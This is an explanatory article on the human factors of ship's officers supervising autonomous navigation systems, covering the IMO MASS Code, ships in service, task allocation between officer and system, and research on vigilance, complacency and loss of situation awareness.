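# From Navigator to Supervisor: Human Factors When Ship's Officers Oversee Autonomous Navigation

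## What changes when a watchkeeper becomes a supervisor

A ship's officer who supervises autonomous navigation monitors a system that steers the ship and avoids collisions by itself, and takes control when the system cannot handle a situation. The officer may work on the bridge or in a control room on land. This supervision is a subject within human factors, the study of how people perform when they use machines and follow procedures. Many ideas about it come from aviation and industrial control rooms, where people began supervising automatic systems decades before they did at sea.

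On a conventional ship this officer is the watchkeeper, or officer of the watch, who is in charge of navigating for a set period (often four hours) on behalf of the master, the ship's captain. An autonomous navigation system can do much of this work. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, defines such a system in its *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) as one that can navigate a ship without human intervention under specified conditions. A maritime autonomous surface ship, or MASS, is a ship that can operate, to varying degrees, without human interaction.

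Shipowners want these systems largely because they are short of crew. Most crew members in Japan's domestic shipping are in their fifties, according to The Nippon Foundation's *Autonomous Seas* (2026), and some 400 inhabited islands depend on that shipping. The foundation, a Japanese grant-making body, wants half of the country's coastal vessels to operate autonomously by 2040. It also cites safety, attributing roughly 80% of marine accidents to human error. That figure leaves out the accidents that people prevented, so it can't show how a ship would fare with fewer people.

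### An ordinary watch

An officer on a container ship might take over the watch at midnight, after reading and signing the master's night orders. Under the University of Washington's *SMM 7.1.2 Bridge Watch Turnover Procedure*, written for a research ship, such orders may cover navigation, weather and the procedure for calling the master. At two in the morning the ship is heading north at 15 knots, some miles off a coast. An autopilot holds the heading, as it does on most ships for most of a sea passage. So even on an ordinary watch, the officer rarely moves the rudder, and instead chooses the heading and spends the time on the work needed to choose it well.

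Much of a watchkeeper's work is keeping a lookout, which is also a legal duty. The officer and a second crew member scan the horizon and listen, and the officer compares what they see with the radar and with the identity signals that other ships broadcast. A small wooden boat may show a light but return no radar echo, and an echo with no visible light may come from rain or from a boat whose lamp has failed.

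Every so often the officer fixes the ship's position. The satellite receiver already plots a position on the electronic chart, and a careful officer checks it against an independent source, such as a radar range to a headland, compass bearings of two lighthouses, or the depth under the keel. The check is meant to catch errors that the receiver's own display may not show.

Then a ship's lights appear 45 degrees to starboard, six nautical miles away. The officer takes a compass bearing, waits a few minutes and takes another. If the bearing stays the same while the distance shrinks, the two ships are going to collide. If the other ship is heading west, also at 15 knots, the distance between them shrinks at 15 × √2, or about 21 knots, and they will meet in 17 minutes. The radar's tracking computer shows the distance at the closest point of approach, here zero, and the time until the ships reach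 it.

Under the collision regulations, the ship that has the other on its starboard side must keep clear. The officer checks the new heading for shallow water and other traffic, then turns 40 degrees to starboard at four miles, with 11 minutes left. The container ship will now pass behind the other at a distance of 1.4 miles. The officer keeps taking bearings to confirm this, then returns the ship to its course.

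The officer calls the master if fog comes down, traffic gets too thick, another ship does something odd, or the position fixes disagree. Masters commonly add a general order to call them if in doubt.

None of the work in this hour was difficult, but by doing it the officer learned where the ship was, which vessels were nearby and why the ship turned when it did.

### The same hour with the system in charge

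The IMO Code divides navigation into four sub-functions: voyage planning, situational awareness, avoiding collisions and groundings, and carrying out and monitoring the route. A system may perform any or all of them, but the master must approve the voyage plan before the system can use it.

NYK's *MEGURI2040 Fully Autonomous Ship Program* (2026) describes the system that the Japanese shipping company chose for a new car carrier. The system gathers information from the surroundings using image recognition and automatic analysis of radar targets. It displays the risk of collision, then plans and carries out an avoiding manoeuvre under the crew's supervision. The crew can switch to manual control at once.

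At two in the morning, the system detects the crossing ship by camera and radar and displays a proposed track that bends to starboard. At four miles, the container ship turns without the officer having taken a bearing or given an order. The officer still has to check whether the lights outside match the symbols on the screen, whether the position the system relies on is correct, and whether the planned turn is early enough and leads into clear water. On a quiet night, the ship will follow the same track and arrive at the same time whether the officer makes all of these checks or none.

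The officer still takes over in the conditions that made an ordinary watch hardest. Satoru Kuwahara, who directs MEGURI2040, the Japanese programme that developed the system, told NYK that the system can run a ship without people on board when conditions permit. He said the design leaves room for human intervention when traffic is congested and the risk of collision is much higher, or when the system becomes less stable.

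Fewer people may also share the watch. A Japanese coastal cargo ship of 749 gross tons or more normally has six people for navigational watches, two on each of three shifts. Kuwahara expects the system to replace one person on each shift, leaving three in total. For a company that cannot find crew, this reduction may determine whether the ship sails, but it also removes the colleague most likely to notice that the officer has missed something.

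### Three jobs that share a name

People who write about autonomous ships use "operator" for at least three kinds of work. A bridge supervisor is on board and watches the system navigate. A shore supervisor watches it on screens in a remote operations centre, a site away from the ship where people can operate some or all of its functions. A remote controller is also ashore but steers the ship, by joystick or by ordering headings and speeds over a data link. People were doing all three jobs for ships at sea in 2026.

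*Genbu*, a 134.9-metre container ship with supervisors on the bridge, entered regular service between Kobe and Tokyo on 30 January 2026, according to The Nippon Foundation's *World's 1st Automated Coastal Container Vessel (MASS) Enters Commercial Service* (2026). The foundation describes the ship's navigation as equivalent to "Level 4", a grade borrowed from self-driving cars for operation without human intervention in a designated area under certain conditions. However, the classification society ClassNK (2026), which inspects and certifies ships, gave *Genbu* a notation for conditional autonomy from berth to berth, with a human monitoring the system. Riviera's *ClassNK awards first MASS notation to coastal container ship* (2026) adds that the crew can take control if there are problems. Someone setting up a watch should rely on the certificate, because the publicity can mislead.

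Ocean Infinity, a marine survey company, supervises vessels from shore every day. *Operating Without People at Sea Doesn't Mean Operating Without People* (Haagensen, 2026) describes its coastal surveillance work in the Middle East, where people in a control centre on land can monitor several uncrewed vessels at once and intervene when required. Haagensen is an executive of the company, so this is the company's own account, though he concedes that a small team can oversee several vessels only if the data flow and procedures support it. Another survey company, OMS Group, opened a centre in Singapore in September 2026 to supervise its uncrewed vessels and staffs it with certified master mariners, according to MarineLink's *OMS Group Opens Remote Operations Centre in Singapore* (2026).

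The nearest case to a remote controller is the team behind *Reach Remote 1*, a 24-metre uncrewed vessel that inspects equipment on the seabed. *Remotely Controlled Vessel Makes Port Call in Historic Milestone* (Wylie, 2026) reports that she entered the port of Aberdeen in June 2026 under remote control from an operations centre in Norway. *UK–Norway collaboration enables vital offshore energy operations* (Maritime and Coastguard Agency, 2026) describes how British and Norwegian regulators first had to find a legal route for her to work in British waters. Three contracts from the energy company Equinor were expected to fill most of her capacity from April to September, according to OE Digital's *Reach Subsea Secures Equinor Contracts for Uncrewed Vessel Operations*. "Remote control" can mean steering with a joystick in the harbour or sending a heading to an autopilot in open water, and the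 person ashore is a helmsman only when using the joystick.

The distinction matters because the jobs go wrong in different ways. A remote controller gives every order and so knows what the ship is doing, but sees the water only through cameras and depends on the link. A bridge supervisor can look out of the window and feel the ship move, but has little to do. A shore supervisor has little to do and also depends on the cameras and the link. *Developing Human-Autonomy Teaming Strategies for Maritime Cyber Security Resilience*, an interview study by Palbar Misas, Tam and Jones, states that remote operators lose situation awareness because they rely solely on data, technology and connectivity. The study takes this as a premise and did not measure it, but it is hard to see how it could be wrong for someone who sees the sea only over a network.

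The IMO Code uses the term "remote operator" for both supervisors and controllers, defining it as a qualified person who operates some or all functions of a ship from a remote operations centre. One person may also switch between the two jobs within a minute. In *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner*, Krogness describes a Norwegian design in which the shore crew normally sees only the most critical information about several ships. When one ship runs into difficulty, an alert sounds and the screens change to the full view that the crew of *Reach Remote 1* has now. Any assessment of such a centre has to cover both jobs and the transition between them.

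### What is in service

The table draws on The Nippon Foundation (2026) for the Japanese ships, on Krogness for *Marit* and on Wylie for *Reach Remote 1*.

| Ship | Type | Waters | State in 2026 | Where the people are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Olympia Dream Seto* | Passenger ferry, 942 gross tons | Seto Inland Sea, Japan | In service since December 2025 | On board |
| *Genbu* | Container ship, 5,689 gross tons | Kobe to Tokyo | In service since January | On board |
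| *Hokuren Maru No. 2* | Vehicle and trailer carrier, 11,413 gross tons | Hitachi to Kushiro, Japan | In service | On board |
| *Mikage* | Container ship, 749 gross tons | Kobe to Nagoya | In service | On board |
| *Marit* | All-electric ship for fjord crossings | Oslofjord, Norway | Awaiting final approval in July | Two on board |
| *Reach Remote 1* | Seabed inspection vessel, 24 metres | North Sea | In service | Ashore in Norway |

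The last column needs justifying for the Japanese ships because the Nippon Foundation's *Japanese Consortia Start Commercial Service of Two Fully Autonomous Ships* (2026) credits *Hokuren Maru No. 2* with "fully crewless operations". NYK explains, however, that the official inspections these ships passed allow them to sail with their own crew but without the system's developers on board. Kuwahara describes the concept behind the present system as an unmanned bridge on a ship that still carries people, and treats the completely unmanned ship as an idea for the future. Two centres on land support the four ships, and the centres' role may grow. For now, remote operators are not yet in service, according to the Japanese seafarer-training agency JMETS, which has built a simulated remote operations centre to study the skills they would need.

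On larger merchant ships in 2026, the supervisor is nearly always on board. Supervision from shore is established mainly on small survey and surveillance craft, which carry no passengers and little or no cargo. Evidence from those craft may not apply to a 10,000-ton ship that needs a long distance to stop. The announcements by the foundation and ClassNK do not report how often the officer had to step in, which is the number a person planning such a watch would most want.

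### Supervisory control, situation awareness and being out of the loop

Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed the idea of supervisory control from the 1960s onwards. In his account, a person gives instructions to a computer from time to time and receives information from it. The computer runs the control loop, repeatedly sensing, comparing and acting without waiting for the person. The person sets goals, monitors and intervenes, but does not steer continuously.

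Sheridan divided the supervisor's work into five roles, and each has a counterpart on the bridge. The officer plans the route with the master and teaches the system, for example by setting the smallest distance at which it may pass another ship. The officer then monitors the system and intervenes when it is about to do something unwise. Finally, the officer learns from experience, for example by noticing that the system turns late for fishing boats and telling the relieving officer.

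By this definition, a watchkeeper using an ordinary autopilot is already a supervisor of sorts. The autopilot runs an inner loop, comparing the ship's heading with the ordered heading and moving the rudder. The officer runs an outer loop, comparing the traffic and the chart with the plan and changing the ordered heading. The main change with an autonomous navigation system is that it runs the outer loop too, so long experience with autopilots is a poor guide to supervising one.

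The standard definition of situation awareness comes from Mica Endsley, an American human factors engineer, who divided it into three levels in 1995. The first is perception, when the officer sees white lights and a red one six miles off, 45 degrees to starboard. The second is comprehension, when the officer understands that the bearing is steady, so the ships are on course to collide and the container ship must give way. The third is projection, when the officer works out that the ships will collide in 17 minutes, or pass 1.4 miles apart after a 40-degree turn. A person can reach the lower levels without the higher ones. For example, an officer may be able to point to every ship on the radar without having worked out which one is a threat.

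The IMO Code defines situational awareness in nearly the same way, but adds awareness of the condition of all relevant systems. This addition suits a supervisor, who has to know the state of the navigation system as well as conditions at sea. Under the same Code, the navigation system should also maintain "adequate situational awareness", and using the term for both the officer and the system can cause trouble. If the system has correctly tracked every vessel within ten miles but the officer could not identify any of them, the ship has situational awareness on paper even though the person who may have to take over has none.

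Such an officer is out of the loop, meaning no longer following the situation well enough to step in effectively. In the crossing example, the officer is busy with paperwork when the system turns the ship 40 degrees to starboard, with the other ship four miles away. Three minutes later the system loses a sensor and hands over control. The officer looks up and finds the ship well off its planned heading, with the other ship's lights almost dead ahead at 2.8 miles. The natural correction is to return to the planned course, but that would cut the passing distance from 1.4 miles to less than half a mile (ignoring the time the ship takes to turn). An officer with the same licence, screen and view from the window who had made the original turn would know its purpose and stay on the new heading.

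### The MASS Code, and the problem it leaves with the officer

The MASS Code is IMO's first set of safety provisions written for autonomous and remotely operated ships. IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted it as resolution MSC.595(111) at its session of 13 to 22 May 2026, and it took effect on 1 July 2026. The Code is non-mandatory and covers cargo ships under chapter I of SOLAS, the main international convention on safety at sea, along with their remote operations centres. It does not cover high-speed cargo craft, warships or government ships on non-commercial service. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) gives the timetable for making the Code mandatory. The committee is due to start work at its December 2026 session on a framework for gathering experience with the Code. IMO plans to develop a mandatory version in 2028 and expects to adopt it by 1 July 2030,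 for entry into force on 1 January 2032.

The Code does not formally cover the six ships in the table, which are providing the experience. Chapter I of SOLAS deals in general with international voyages and exempts cargo ships below 500 gross tons, although the committee invited governments to apply the Code to smaller ships as far as practicable. Four of the six carry cargo or passengers on Japanese domestic routes, *Marit* is for crossing a Norwegian fjord, and *Reach Remote 1* is far below the tonnage limit. The Code is still the best statement of what governments expect of a supervisor, and many national rules will probably borrow from it.

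Under the IMO Code, the crew members and remote operators responsible for the ship should be ready at any moment to take over the system's work without putting that work at risk. They should have ample time and enough information to establish situation awareness before taking over, though the provision does not specify how much time is "ample". Their duties should be designed to keep them attentive.

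These provisions require a supervisor to be as ready as an officer on an ordinary watch, who stays ready by taking bearings all night. The supervisor has to reach the same readiness without that work, a difficulty the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge counted among the "ironies of automation" in 1983. On most nights the supervisor will do only a small part of the old job, but must be ready at any minute to do all of it, most likely in the worst traffic or when a system is failing.

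## Deciding which navigation tasks the system takes and which the officer keeps

How often a supervising officer must do the whole job at short notice depends on how much of it is automated and when the system hands it back. A company can let the manufacturer decide this, by buying whatever has been automated and leaving the rest to the officer, or it can go through the watch task by task and decide for itself which tasks to automate.

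Designers who choose how to divide the tasks often start from a list that the psychologist Paul Fitts published in 1951 of what people do better and what machines do better. People are good at picking up faint sights and sounds, improvising and using judgement, while machines respond quickly, repeat routines and calculate. Frizell and Weir (2024), in *Perils of the Human Operator in Maritime Autonomous Systems*, consider most of the list still true. On a bridge, designers following it would give steering and calculations to the system and leave the officer to deal with a fishing boat that behaves oddly. But the officer can only judge the boat's intentions after following the traffic for a while, and the designers would have given that work to the system too.

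### Splitting each task into four parts

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task more finely, into acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do and acting. A designer can automate each part to a different level. For the crossing ship in the earlier example, acquiring information means detecting its lights and radar echo, and analysing it means working out that the bearing is steady and the ships will collide. Deciding means choosing to turn 40 degrees to starboard, and acting means moving the rudder.

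The levels of automated decision-making describe how much say the officer keeps. At a low level, the system offers several turns and the officer picks one. At higher levels, it proposes a single turn and waits for approval, or makes the turn unless the officer objects within a set time. At the highest level, it turns without telling anyone.

The IMO Code uses the same four parts to define a "control action", which can be acquiring information, analysing it, making a decision or carrying out an action. One worksheet can therefore serve both the design and the approval of the ship. A company could fill it in as follows.

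1. List the tasks of a real watch, preferably by sitting through several, in daylight and at night. Job descriptions tend to leave out small things such as answering the radio. *What factors may influence decision-making* (2022), a systematic review of research on people who work with uncrewed vehicles, points to hierarchical task analysis, which breaks a goal into smaller and smaller steps. Researchers have already used it on collision avoidance by autonomous ships.
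2. Split each task into the four parts.
3. Assign each part to a particular role or system, and write down whether it is on board or ashore.
4. Name whoever supervises each part. The Code allows software to supervise software, but the people responsible for the ship must still be able to understand the system's output and override it.
5. Repeat the exercise for each phase of the voyage, and for abnormal situations and emergencies.

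The answers go into two documents. The task allocation summary describes who does what in normal, abnormal and emergency situations, in enough detail for the authorities to judge the workload. A record attached to the ship's safety certificate contains a table showing who performs each function, who supervises it and where they are. The table has a separate row for each mode in which a function operates. The mode specifies whether the function runs autonomously or by remote control, and whether there are people on board. The summary also helps determine the minimum crew, so a mistake in the allocation can leave the ship short of people.

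The allocation is also part of the operational envelope, the documented capabilities and limits within which the authorities have approved the ship to operate. Each system has narrower limits, which the Code calls its operational design domain. If a camera fails on a clear night, the camera system is outside its domain, but the ship can stay inside its envelope if an officer at the window can replace the camera. The Code calls this a degraded state. If nobody is on the bridge, the same failure might take the ship outside its envelope and into a fallback state predefined for that situation.

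### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains what tends to happen when designers skip this work. The paper is about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft. It starts with a designer who considers operators unreliable and wants to remove them from the system.

The designer automates whatever can be automated, and the operator keeps the rest, which Bainbridge calls "an arbitrary collection of tasks". On a ship, the system might keep clear of merchant ships that broadcast their identity and leave the officer to deal with unlit boats, fishing fleets and vessels that ignore the rules.

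An operator who monitors a system gets less practice at controlling it. Physical skills deteriorate without use, and people are slow to recall knowledge they rarely need, so an experienced operator may eventually become an inexperienced one. Bainbridge also suspected that the first automated plants relied on skills their operators had learned through manual control, which later generations of operators would not have.

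The operator also lacks an up-to-date picture of the situation. Someone in control keeps in mind predictions and half-made decisions about the next few minutes, and these take time to build up. Manual operators in some plants came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An officer who has been doing paperwork while the system steers has to build that picture from scratch.

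The system hands over control when something is wrong. The operator then needs more skill than usual and less other work, but has less skill and more work.

Bainbridge also notes that a company installs an automated system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check it. If the system processes more factors than a person can, and faster, the operator can't follow its decisions as they happen and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

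The argument applies only partly to ships. Its starting point describes the Japanese system well, since Kuwahara expects people to step in when traffic is congested. Handovers are less certain to come at a bad time, because the system can hand over control at a place the crew knew about in advance, such as the approach to a port. Officers also usually have more time than drivers. The officer in the crossing example had 11 minutes left at four miles, while a driver may have seconds.

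That extra time also makes checking easier, provided the system chooses turns an officer would recognise. Bainbridge recommended that a computer under human supervision make decisions using methods and at a speed the person can follow, even if this is less efficient. A system that passes other ships at half a mile because it has calculated that this is enough may save fuel, but the officer will find it harder to tell a precise manoeuvre from a mistake.

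### Does more automation make failures worse?

Endsley and Kiris tested part of this argument in 1995. They gave participants a car navigation task and an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to recommend a choice. They varied how much control each participant kept, then made the program fail. Participants with poorer situation awareness took longer to decide after the failure, and those who had kept more control lost less awareness. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of the loss was that people had switched from working things out to passively taking in the program's answers.

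Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, call the general pattern the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree has further to fall. More automation improves performance and reduces workload while the automation works, but makes performance worse when it fails. The evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. For each experiment, the analysts ranked the conditions from least to most automated, counting both a later stage and a higher level as more automation. They then calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings, which is +1 if every step up in automation goes with a higher score and −1 if every step goes with a lower one.

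| Measure | Average tau | p (one-tailed) |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | +0.51 | 0.0005 |
| Performance after the automation failed | −0.34 | 0.031 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 | 0.049 |
| Workload | −0.24 | 0.056 |

For Endsley and Kiris's experiment alone, tau was −0.84 both for performance after the failure and for situation awareness.

The benefit in routine work is much better established than the harm. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if automation had no effect. The p-values here come from one-tailed tests, which count only results in the predicted direction. Ordinary two-tailed tests would double them, and then neither the loss of awareness nor the poorer performance after a failure would pass the usual threshold of 0.05. Only about half of the experiments contributed to the figure for performance after a failure.

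The meta-analysis also suggests that the harm is most likely to begin when automation goes from analysing information to choosing the action. On a bridge, this would make a display that detects ships and calculates how close they will pass safer than a system that chooses the turn, as the Japanese systems do.

It is not always clear which tasks the system should take. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and Kaber divided a simulated control task into monitoring, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. Thirty people tried various ways of sharing these steps with a computer. Automating implementation helped most in normal conditions but slowed recovery after a failure, which fits the lumberjack pattern. Contrary to that pattern, people had less workload and better situation awareness when the computer selected the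 option. Results were worse when the person and the computer generated options together than when either did so alone. A company that plans to have the officer and the system each suggest a turn, and then compare the suggestions, should try this in a simulator first.

Jamieson and Skraaning, in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019), doubted that these findings carried over to real work, because most of the pooled experiments had used novices on simplified tasks. They gave expert operators realistic control tasks in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant and did not find the predicted trade-off. Wickens and his colleagues replied that the simulation, the measures and the results did not properly test the effect.

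In an exchange before that study appeared, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with Kaber, who had helped build one of these scales, that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. They wanted researchers to study the problems that designers of real workplaces face.

A ship's officer resembles the nuclear operators more than the novices, at least in training. But an officer alone on watch at two in the morning has less support than a control room crew, and nobody in this dispute tested a ship's bridge. The boundary is best used as a warning. Buyers of a system that chooses the action should ask for evidence that officers like their own can recover when it chooses badly.

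### The case for handing tasks over

Even if the lumberjack effect is real, automating may still be right, because most nights are routine. Suppose an officer working alone mishandles 5 of every 1,000 encounters with other ships. A system handles every encounter perfectly except those it hands back, and the officer, now out of the loop, mishandles one in five of these. If the system hands back 10 of every 1,000 encounters, the officer mishandles 2 and the ship is safer. At 50, the officer mishandles 10 and the ship is more dangerous. The break-even point is 25. These figures are invented, and a real system would also make mistakes without handing over, but a buyer still needs to know how often officers have to step in, because the ship's safety depends on it.

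*What factors may influence decision-making* gives another reason to automate, the hope that automation will reduce workload and free people for the abnormal situations they handle better than machines. The review also warns that badly designed automation adds work. The crew of an airliner that struck the seawall at Boston's Logan airport in 1973 had been trying to interpret their automated flight director instead of watching their altitude, heading and airspeed, which contributed to the accident.

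A more cautious step is to automate part of the lookout and leave decisions to the officer. Orca AI sells a system that does this. The Maritime Executive's *AI Navigation's Advocates Put a Premium on Human Skill*, published in September 2026, reports that real-world test data suggest such systems reduce the risk of collision, but it gives no figures. Its evidence comes from Yarden Gross, who runs Orca AI, and Torsten Pedersen, who took the product from small trials to 100 ships at the shipping company Seaspan and now manages ships for CMA CGM.

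Pedersen's team used the system's recordings to analyse how captains manoeuvred when entering and leaving port. They gave the captains feedback, and by Pedersen's account safety improved immediately. They also found that some risky patterns came from local pilots' decisions, and raised this with the pilots. This is some evidence for coaching captains with recorded data, but it doesn't show that an officer with the system notices a small boat sooner than an officer without it. To test that, someone other than the seller would have to compare the two on the same encounters and count missed boats and false alarms. Pedersen thinks the technology helps only able and motivated crews, and does not expect to see unmanned ships in his lifetime, except in trials.

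### A bridge left unmanned in the open ocean

Most of the systems described so far keep an officer on the bridge to watch, but a concept announced in June 2026 would leave the bridge unmanned under defined low-risk conditions, such as an open-ocean passage. MarineLink's *ABS and Partners to Develop Conditional Unmanned Bridge* (2026) describes a study by the classification society ABS, the shipowner Polaris Shipping, the shipbuilder HD Hyundai Heavy Industries and Avikus, which makes autonomous navigation systems. The ship is an ore carrier of 325,000 deadweight tons, and its crew would stay on board.

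Polaris will use data from its own ships, including crew response times, to set the limits of those conditions. One attraction is fewer hours of labour, according to The Maritime Executive's *Polaris Evaluates "Unmanned Bridge" for Open-Ocean Navigation*. The project is still a concept study, so it can't yet show whether the idea is safe.

Frizell and Weir adapted the levels of automation used for cars to the roles on a warship. They advise designers to avoid having the automation in control while a person monitors it, because people monitor badly and the automation is likely to fail quickly and in a complex situation. The car industry's level 3 is slightly different, because the driver may look away until the car asks for help. For cars, Frizell and Weir prefer automation that needs no monitoring within a known area and formally hands over control at its edge. The conditional unmanned bridge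 follows this pattern. On *Genbu*, a human monitors the system from berth to berth, which is the arrangement they advise against.

However, Frizell and Weir reject even the planned handover for warships, because battle damage can force a handover at any moment. An unlit boat or a radar failure could also force a sudden handover on an ore carrier. Their paper is based on other people's findings and includes no experiment.

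The partners have not published a division of tasks. The table shows one that would fit their description. It uses the Code's four navigation sub-functions and covers only the hours when the bridge is empty.

| Sub-function | Acquire | Analyse | Decide | Act | Supervise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyage planning | System | System | Master | System | Master |
| Situational awareness | System | System | System decides whether to call the officer | System sounds the alarm | Nobody, until the alarm sounds |
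| Avoiding collisions and groundings | System | System | System, within set limits | System | Officer on call |
| Carrying out and monitoring the route | System | System | System, within set limits | System | Officer on call |

**Voyage planning.** The master has to approve the plan, and the Code requires the same approval for any change to it. Because of this safeguard, if the forecast worsens while the master is asleep, the system must wake the master or carry on with the old plan. The master can avoid some of these calls by approving alternatives in advance, along with a permitted distance either side of the track.

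If the master sets that distance too small, an ordinary avoiding turn will set off an alert. In the crossing example, the 40-degree turn takes the ship about 1.3 miles off its track by the time the other vessel is closest, which would exceed a one-mile limit.

**Situational awareness** is the weakest row. On a conventional watch, the officer can spot a wooden boat that the radar has missed. With the bridge empty, nobody makes that check, and the system also relies on its own sensors to determine whether the bridge may stay empty. The Code suggests that an envelope might limit traffic to a certain number of ships within six nautical miles. A system that fails to detect three boats will also leave them out of that count and report less traffic than there is. The partners could add a sensor that works on a different principle, or allow an empty bridge only in good visibility. Whether an empty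 bridge can satisfy the legal duty to keep a lookout is a separate problem.

Avoiding groundings is much easier to automate than avoiding collisions. Electronic charts, satellite positioning and the autopilot already do most of what is needed to keep a ship from running aground, and Porathe (2023) considers that technology mature in *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*. Officers still avoid collisions by hand on most ships, partly because the collision regulations use phrases such as "in ample time" that are hard to turn into software. The best argument for introducing autonomous navigation on the open ocean first is that groundings are unlikely and collisions rarer there.

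The officer's response time helps set the envelope. Suppose the officer on call needs ten minutes to reach the bridge and understand the traffic. In the crossing example the ships approach each other at 21 knots, so they cover 3.5 miles in that time. For the officer to be ready to decide when the ships are four miles apart, the system has to call when they are 7.5 miles apart. A traffic limit that counts only ships within six miles would therefore give the warning too late.

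**Carrying out and monitoring the route.** In mid-ocean there is no headland or lighthouse to check the satellite position against. An error of a few miles does little harm there, but it matters a great deal near land. The officer should therefore return and check the position while there is still plenty of deep water ahead.

The arrangement also has to meet the Code's requirement for constant readiness. An officer doing other work nearby might meet it, but one asleep in a cabin would struggle to. The partners' response-time data may show how much difference being awake and nearby makes. If the officer on call has to stay awake and close to the bridge, the arrangement will save fewer hours than a shipowner might hope.

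### How a poor division reveals itself

Some faults are visible in the worksheet before the ship sails, and the easiest to find is an unassigned task. The four sub-functions leave out much of what an officer does on a watch, such as answering a radio call, noticing a distress flare or responding to the fire alarm panel. An officer on the bridge does these things without being assigned them, but once the bridge is empty, they all need to be assigned.

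A task can also be left unassigned when two systems both work as designed. Porathe reconstructs the case of the cruise ship *Viking Sky* from interim reports and press coverage. In March 2019 the ship was in a storm off the Norwegian coast with 1,373 people on board when readings of low lubricating oil led the automation to shut down its diesel generators. The ship lost all propulsion and drifted to within about a ship's length of grounding before the crew restarted the engines.

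The automation was assigned to protect the generators, but apparently neither it nor the crew was assigned to weigh a damaged generator against a wrecked ship. Porathe would have let the crew defer the shutdown, since sheltered water was only about half an hour away, although the generators might have failed even then. A worksheet that covered only navigation would not have included this decision, so whoever fills it in should also list every automatic action elsewhere on the ship that can stop the engines or disable the steering.

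A supervisor with nothing to decide is harder to spot, because the worksheet has a name in the box. For each name, the assessor can ask what that person would see if the system were wrong, and what they would do about it. If the answer is that the system would sound an alarm, the person isn't checking the system, and Bainbridge's question of who notices when the alarm fails still needs an answer. Making the officer keep a log doesn't solve this, as she pointed out, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

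This kind of supervisor can appear by accident when a company merges jobs. Frizell and Weir describe a team in which each operator controls one subtask with some help from automation. The company then fully automates two of the subtasks and has one operator watch both. This appears to save a post, but the remaining operator now monitors two subtasks instead of performing one.

The last part of the worksheet to check is the emergency section. Writing "officer takes over" in every row can give one person too many tasks at once, even though each row looks reasonable alone. On a watch reduced from two people to one, the same officer may have to steer, keep a lookout, answer the radio, silence the alarms and call the master within the same few minutes.

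## Keeping the supervisor attentive through a quiet watch

Even a sensible division of tasks leaves the officer with hours in which the system needs no help. An officer can miss trouble during those hours for two reasons. The first is the vigilance decrement, in which people get worse at detecting rare signals the longer they monitor. The second is complacency, which means checking an automatic system less than its actual reliability warrants, and which appears mostly in people who have other work to do. A company has to distinguish between the two, because giving a bored officer paperwork may relieve the boredom but encourage complacency.

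### Watching too long and checking too little

The British psychologist Norman Mackworth measured the vigilance decrement in the 1940s for the Royal Air Force, which wanted to know how long radar operators could search for submarines before they started missing them. His participants sat alone for two hours watching a pointer on a blank dial. The pointer jumped once a second, and twelve times in each half hour it jumped twice as far as usual. They had to press a key whenever they saw a double jump. They missed about 16% in the first half hour, 26% in the second, and 27 to 28% after that.

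People watching a blank dial went from missing two signals in twelve to missing three, and nearly all of the decline came within the first hour. An officer on a bridge has more to look at, but the important signal may come once a month. Performance also declines in livelier tasks. Drivers who watched for hazards in a simulated, partly automated car got worse over 40 minutes and reported high workload and stress, so monitoring is harder work than it looks. An experiment by Veitch and colleagues on supervising ships from shore compared 5 minutes of monitoring with 30, but even 30 minutes is only an eighth of a four-hour watch.

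Raja Parasuraman, who helped devise the four-part division of tasks, looked for complacency in the laboratory. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (1992), he, Bahri and colleagues had 24 adults operate a simulated aircraft on a computer screen. The participants kept a target centred with a joystick and managed the fuel by hand while a computer monitored four gauges and corrected faults. They had ten seconds to catch any fault the computer missed.

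Each ten-minute block contained 16 faults. For half of the participants, the computer caught the same number in every block, 14 for some people and 9 for others. For the other half, it alternated between 14 and 9 from block to block.

People with the inconsistent computer were soon catching more than 80% of the faults it missed, while people with the consistent computer caught about a third on average. When the computer stopped catching any faults in the last 20 minutes, those used to a consistent computer improved, but they never caught as many as the other group.

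Surprisingly, people whose computer consistently missed seven faults in every block were not significantly more watchful than people whose computer consistently missed two. They seem to have settled into a habit because the computer behaved steadily, whether or not it was reliable enough to trust.

A 1993 article by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, apparently on the same experiment, reports that the gap opened after about 20 minutes and that people detected failures very efficiently when watching the gauges was their only task. This suggests that the danger on a bridge comes from whatever else the officer is doing while the system navigates.

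No authority would approve an autonomous navigation system that misses one fault in eight, so the experiment can't be used to predict how often an officer will miss a failure. Parasuraman and his colleagues suspected that people would also become complacent with computers that were right more than 99% of the time, but they did not test this.

A related problem, automation bias, is the tendency to rely on an automatic aid instead of one's own observation. It leads to errors of omission, as when an officer overlooks a boat because the screen doesn't show it, and errors of commission, as when the officer approves a bad turn because the system proposed it. The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports that experts show both complacency and automation bias, that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation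 bias. A standing order to "remain vigilant" therefore offers almost no protection.

### The grounding of the *Royal Majesty*

The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston at noon on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. The following night the ship ran aground on a shoal east of Nantucket Island, 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue cost about $7 million. *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on its investigation, is a detailed account of officers failing to supervise an automatic navigation system.

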